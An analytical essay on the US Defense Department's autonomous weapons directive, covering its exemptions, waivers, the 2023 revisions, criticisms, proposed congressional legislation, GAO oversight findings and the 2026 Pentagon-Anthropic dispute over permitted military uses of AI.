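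A munition sent to find and destroy any radar of a given model must go through senior review. It is not exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon, because no operator has chosen a particular radar and a radar model does not count as a specific target group. The other exemptions don't apply because the munition uses explosives and isn't defending anything.

A munition sent to destroy one radar that an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, provided that the department intends to use it only this way. A munition that also has a mode for hunting any radar needs a review, even if crews mostly use the semi-autonomous mode. Commanders need specific approval to send an exempted munition to hunt for any radar.

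If the department approves the radar-hunting version and the Air Force later wants it to attack missile trucks, the weapon needs a new review before formal development and another before fielding, because missile trucks are a substantially different set of targets. Officials can learn little from the radar approval about whether the munition can distinguish a missile truck from a fuel tanker.

### Why supervised air defense is exempt

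The second exemption covers defensive weapons such as Patriot, even though Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. One reason for the exemption is that a crew may have only seconds to stop a group of missiles, and people on the ship or base may die if the defense fails. The task is also narrower than searching for targets across enemy territory, because the weapon protects a known place and engages objects that threaten it. The military had decades of experience with such systems before 2012, and an operator can intervene.

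These are good reasons to have automatic defenses, but weaker reasons to exempt new ones from senior review. The review takes place before development and fielding, so it would not delay the response to an incoming missile. It also covers training, controls and how a weapon behaves in realistic conditions, all of which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Restricting the exemption to weapons with materiel targets does not keep people safe, since both aircraft shot down had crews. The better argument for the exemption is that the ordinary purchasing process already examines familiar kinds of weapons, so senior officials can focus on less familiar ones. The strength of that argument depends on how well the ordinary process works, including the testing office.

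### What changed after 2012

The 2012 exemption for supervised weapons covered only static defense of crewed installations and onboard defense of crewed platforms. In 2023 the department extended it to networked defense, in which a weapon may be far from the base it protects and its supervisor may be in a third place. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. That could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also let a technical fault go uncorrected. A lost link would not necessarily make the weapon ineligible for the exemption, because the glossary defines supervised weapons by whether they are designed to let operators intervene.

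The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that it makes autonomous weapons much easier to use because "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval and then fight a tank formation it happened to meet. He added that the rule against targeting people is vague here, since tanks usually have people inside.

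The directive's text supports him. A weapon that protects a crewed ship can be exempt from senior review only if it is for local defense against a time-critical or saturation attack. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles has neither condition, even though these vehicles have no crew to protect. It does require an operator who can stop the weapon, and the weapon must be defending the vehicle, so a robot sent out to look for tanks should not qualify.

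The department also removed an explicit 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must be unable to select and engage new targets when communications failed or became unreliable. Under that rule, a drone that lost contact could finish attacking the tank its operator had chosen, but it could not choose another target.

Other rules still provide some of this protection. If the department intends a drone to choose new targets after losing contact, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs a senior review unless an exemption applies. The rule on time and area also still applies, but a second tank might be inside the permitted area. The lost protection is mainly against drones that choose new targets because of a design flaw. The 2012 rule required engineers to prevent this, while the 2023 text requires them only to reduce failures in general to acceptable levels.

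Senator Gallego asked in June 2026 how the department would limit the risks if its next revision of the directive shortened testing or sped up fielding. The department had not made a revision public by early December 2026, so the published steps had not changed.

### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate design and testing rules. A service that receives a waiver must still test its weapon, but the senior officials do not have to verify that it has done so.

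Under the 2012 waiver paragraph, the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 paragraph omits this exception, so the deputy secretary can now waive the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete. The review itself is still required, because the waiver does not cover another part of the directive that requires the services to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify.

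Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

The law does not let the committees block a waiver, and they might not hear of one until the weapon has been in combat for weeks. The law also doesn't require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. An earlier law requires annual reports through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves or deploys, including those with waivers. Basumallik and colleagues warn, however,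 that these reports might omit waivers from previous years.

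## Criticisms of the directive and the replies to them

### No weapon is off limits

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic object to the directive letting senior officials approve any autonomous weapon, including one designed to find and kill people. They first reviewed the policy in April 2013, and in 2023 they wrote that many of its shortcomings remained. They want governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and to allow other autonomous weapons only under such control. By their account, more than 70 countries wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions.

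Singling out weapons that target people makes sense. An enemy tank is a military object wherever it is, but a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been one. A machine that attacks people has to interpret behavior as well as recognize shapes, so it can fail in more ways. But a ban on such weapons would not have saved the aircrews that Patriot batteries killed in 2003, because Patriot was targeting missiles. Human Rights Watch itself concedes that the exemption for defenses against sudden attacks "may be legitimate".

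The US government does not support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service summarizes, it argued that automated targeting can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a ban could cause more unintended engagements because militaries would use less accurate weapons instead. Officials have also said that competitors may compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Russia may already have one. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets without an operator.

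The United States relies on the existing law of war, its own reviews and voluntary commitments instead of a treaty. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed its declaration on responsible military use of AI, though Human Rights Watch notes that a code of conduct the United States had proposed in 2021 won little support.

The accuracy argument applies only to weapons that are more accurate, so it supports testing each one and depends on the quality of the tests. A ban would not depend on test results, and the deputy secretary of defense could not waive it as he can waive the senior review. The argument about competitors explains why the United States would want these weapons, but it does not show that they will hit the right targets.

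Human Rights Watch also complains that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so no comparable policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control. This is a fair criticism of the government, but the president or Congress would have to fix it, because the department has no power to bind other agencies.

The directive allows foreign sales of autonomous weapons that pass the existing security and disclosure procedures. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. The weapon would still have its built-in limits, but the buyer might not train crews or monitor the weapon's performance as the directive requires.

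### Judgment without control

Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", its standard for the human role. The government says the omission is deliberate. In another 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it wrote that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. A ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a salvo of missiles, but an operator watching a parked truck usually has time to check the target again.

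According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's standard requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to hunt armored vehicles in a certain area, and cannot call it back, may therefore meet the standard if the decision to launch was careful enough.

Human Rights Watch replies that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. For weapons that go through senior review, the reviewers decide, since they have to verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, who decides is less clear. The government's argument is a good reason not to set one level for all weapons, but the department could still publish a level for each type, such as air-defense guns or drones that search for vehicles.

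The department also removed several references to "control" in 2023. The 2012 text called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that might cause unintended engagements or a "loss of control" to unauthorized people. The new version of that passage calls only for minimizing the probability and consequences of failures. An official told civil society groups that the department made the change "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it.

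This deletion probably matters little, because the deleted words were about hackers and other intruders, and the directive still requires protection against them. Its stated purpose also still mentions unintended engagements. But the distinction between judgment and control is important. If a bus drives into the drone's search area after launch, the commander's good judgment an hour earlier will not help the passengers, but a working means of stopping the drone might.

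The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to fill part of this gap by law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, finished on 10 June 2026, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After an accident like the second Patriot shootdown, where accounts differ over whether anyone meant to fire, such records could show what the computer selected and why, though they could not settle what people intended.

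The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill does define levels of human judgment, but it bases them on how dangerous a weapon's failure would be. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels could help officials decide how closely people should watch a weapon, but the definition does not specify what people must do at either level.

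The bill is more useful on weapons that nobody monitors continuously. It would exempt such a weapon from its requirements if the secretary of defense reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable for the job than approved weapons under continuous supervision. The secretary would then have to notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. The department would thus have to support its claim about accuracy by comparing each weapon with supervised ones.

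The defense bill's provisions on autonomous weapons were not law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but both chambers must agree on one text before it goes to the president. On 3 December, Congress was still considering what to include (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*), so these provisions could still change or be dropped.

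### Who decides that a weapon needs a review

Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, raised three further points in correspondence with Human Rights Watch. The first is that the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 directive and nowhere in the original. It replaced "ensure" in the rules on testing. Human Rights Watch considers the new phrase weaker and reads the new wording as suggesting that the weapon will be robust once testers have followed the required steps.

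The change made the department's promise more realistic, but it also made a broken promise harder to prove. If a weapon built under the old wording attacked a bus, the department had broken its promise. Under the new wording, officials can answer that they had sufficient confidence at the time, which is hard to disprove without a published threshold.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change". In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, he said the department wanted to add the AI policies it had adopted since 2012 and to help people inside and outside the Pentagon understand the directive in the same way. His account gives some reassurance that the department did not mean to lower its standards, but it is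 less helpful to critics who thought the 2012 standards were too low.

Klare's second point was that the directive should make clearer which person or agency decides when a weapon needs senior review. Horowitz said the new working group gathers the information senior officials need and "put[s] the paper package together", while the officials still make the decision. This explains who handles a weapon once it is in the process, but not who decides that it needs review.

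The flow chart gives officials a method for classifying weapons, and a service can ask the working group for advice. But a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to classify it as semi-autonomous. If it does so without asking the group, the weapon may never reach the senior reviewers. Officials must document why they consider a weapon exempt, so an inspector can at least check their reasoning later. An independent office that checked every claimed exemption would be a stronger safeguard, though it would add work for many ordinary guided missile programs.

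Third, Klare argued that the more detailed procedures might speed up the development of autonomous weapons. This might happen because a company is more likely to invest in a weapon if it knows what approval requires. But clear procedures can also lead to the review of weapons that would be missed under vague ones. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the 2023 rules on modified weapons could address an old complaint about armed drones, which escaped proper review because the military first used them unarmed, for surveillance.

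The Coons-Reed bill would make each approval expire after three years. A drone whose software changed slightly every month would then need another review even if no single change was substantial. The directive requires three officials to agree, but the bill would give the main decision to one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.

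### What outsiders can check

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service's explanation that year was that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The spokesperson's statement is also consistent with the possibility that the services categorized their weapons so that none needed a review.

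When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the process set out in the 2012 directive, a Defense Department official said that the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fit the directive but that he could not comment on individual systems. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the military had fielded offensive ones, but also no direct denial from the department. It said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

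The department has a reason to keep a particular weapon's capabilities secret, since an enemy could use the information to defeat it. That reason does not apply to a yearly count of the weapons officials reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted. Congress receives annual reports on approvals and deployments, which provides some outside oversight but does not show the public whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

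*Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 14 October 2026, gives a partial view of a related process. It examines how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, including automatic target recognition. Its chief digital and AI officer writes the guidance, and the services and agencies put it into practice. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the AI office define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that discusses Responsible AI and address its staff shortage.

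As of February 2026, the division responsible for this work had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to Eisner.

GAO also surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different AI project. Eisner reports these answers:

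| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

A team that finds risks can reduce them, so the first answer is not necessarily bad news. The other two are more troubling. The directive requires a monitoring plan before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, so a weapons team that doesn't know whether there will be monitoring must still plan for it before approval. But the survey covered only 10 projects, some of which were not weapons and some of which were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told Eisner that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. The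 survey therefore does not show that anyone broke the directive.

GAO's findings suggest that expert help is scarce just as the department is trying to move faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO also notes that the head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, but the office now sits under the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary is one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development, and the AI office is represented on the working group that advises them. Its staff may find it harder to disagree with a reviewer who is also their boss.

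The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are usually more common than accidents and reveal the same faults before anyone dies. Patriot crews had trouble identifying friendly aircraft during exercises before 2003. A shared record might have made that problem harder to ignore, although somebody would still have had to act on it. Outsiders would benefit only if the department published some of the data.

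### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Some critics think the directive should focus less on individual weapons and more on the software that commands them. Bondar and Mande argue in a CSIS paper that the software connecting sensors to weapons is becoming more important than the drones it directs. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, began in 2016 as a digital map and now combines drone video, satellite images and reports from civilians. Such software can already assign targets, they write, and will soon be able to choose and attack them without an operator. They would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can do this once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one.

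Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers to keep the directive's basic categories but wants the department to clarify how tightly an operator must define a specific target group and where AI agents that plan operations fit. He also warns that autonomy may come to reside mainly in a network of connected systems, which would make definitions built around a single weapon harder to apply. He and CSIS largely agree about the technology but differ over how much of the directive's text to change.

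Suppose software compares satellite images with a database, identifies 30 buildings as ammunition depots, and sends their coordinates to 30 missiles. One of the buildings became a clinic last year, but the database is out of date. The missile sent to that building works as designed and hits the clinic. Tests of the missile would not have revealed the problem, because the error was in the software that chose the building.

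Suppose software lists buildings as targets and missiles then strike them. If no person approves the list, the software and missiles together select and engage the targets, and the Defense Department could reasonably call the combination an autonomous weapon under the directive's current definition. The definition that CSIS proposes would remove any doubt. If an officer approves each building, the software would not meet CSIS's definition, because a person intervened. Yet CSIS also wants the directive to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which would include the software even then, but perhaps also a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers.

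Tan's approach is easier to apply, but clarifying the existing terms would not by itself require anyone to test software that only recommends targets. A better rule would require such testing without classifying every recommendation tool as an autonomous weapon. Testers could then check how often the software recommends a clinic as a target and how often officers notice the error.

CSIS wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Exercises are a sensible place to begin because mistakes there are less likely to kill anyone.

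Tan also shows why better definitions cannot settle every case. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, says a human operator performs its strikes. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous after a 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya without a data link to an operator. The company disputes that label. The same drone could belong in either category depending on how a unit uses it, which outsiders rarely know.

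### The dispute with Anthropic

The question of who may decide that AI is ready for such weapons became public in February 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the Pentagon was using Claude. Officials became concerned that the company might disapprove of some uses and try to restrict them. The Pentagon reportedly asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes".

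Anthropic was willing to change some of its terms but refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense but objected that the most advanced AI systems of the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the orders in two federal courts on 9 March. A district court in California temporarily blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the earlier ruling.

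The two sides were arguing about permission for future uses. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. But GAO notes that the department's January 2026 AI strategy had already called for models free of company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that a military that depends on a supplier's software cannot easily plan operations if the supplier may forbid some of them. Voters can also remove a president, but not a company's chief executive. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that directs drones, partly to protect it from decisions by company executives. The directive also lets the department judge a particular weapon's reliability itself through tests and senior review, and a company's blanket refusal would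 rule out even a weapon that passed.

Anthropic, however, knows its models well, and the directive is supposed to guard against unreliability. Anthropic's refusal would matter most if the department's own checks were weak or if officials waived the senior review. The phrase "all lawful purposes" would not have made up for those failures. The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite, so using Claude in a weapon that had skipped the directive's tests could violate the policy and still be lawful.
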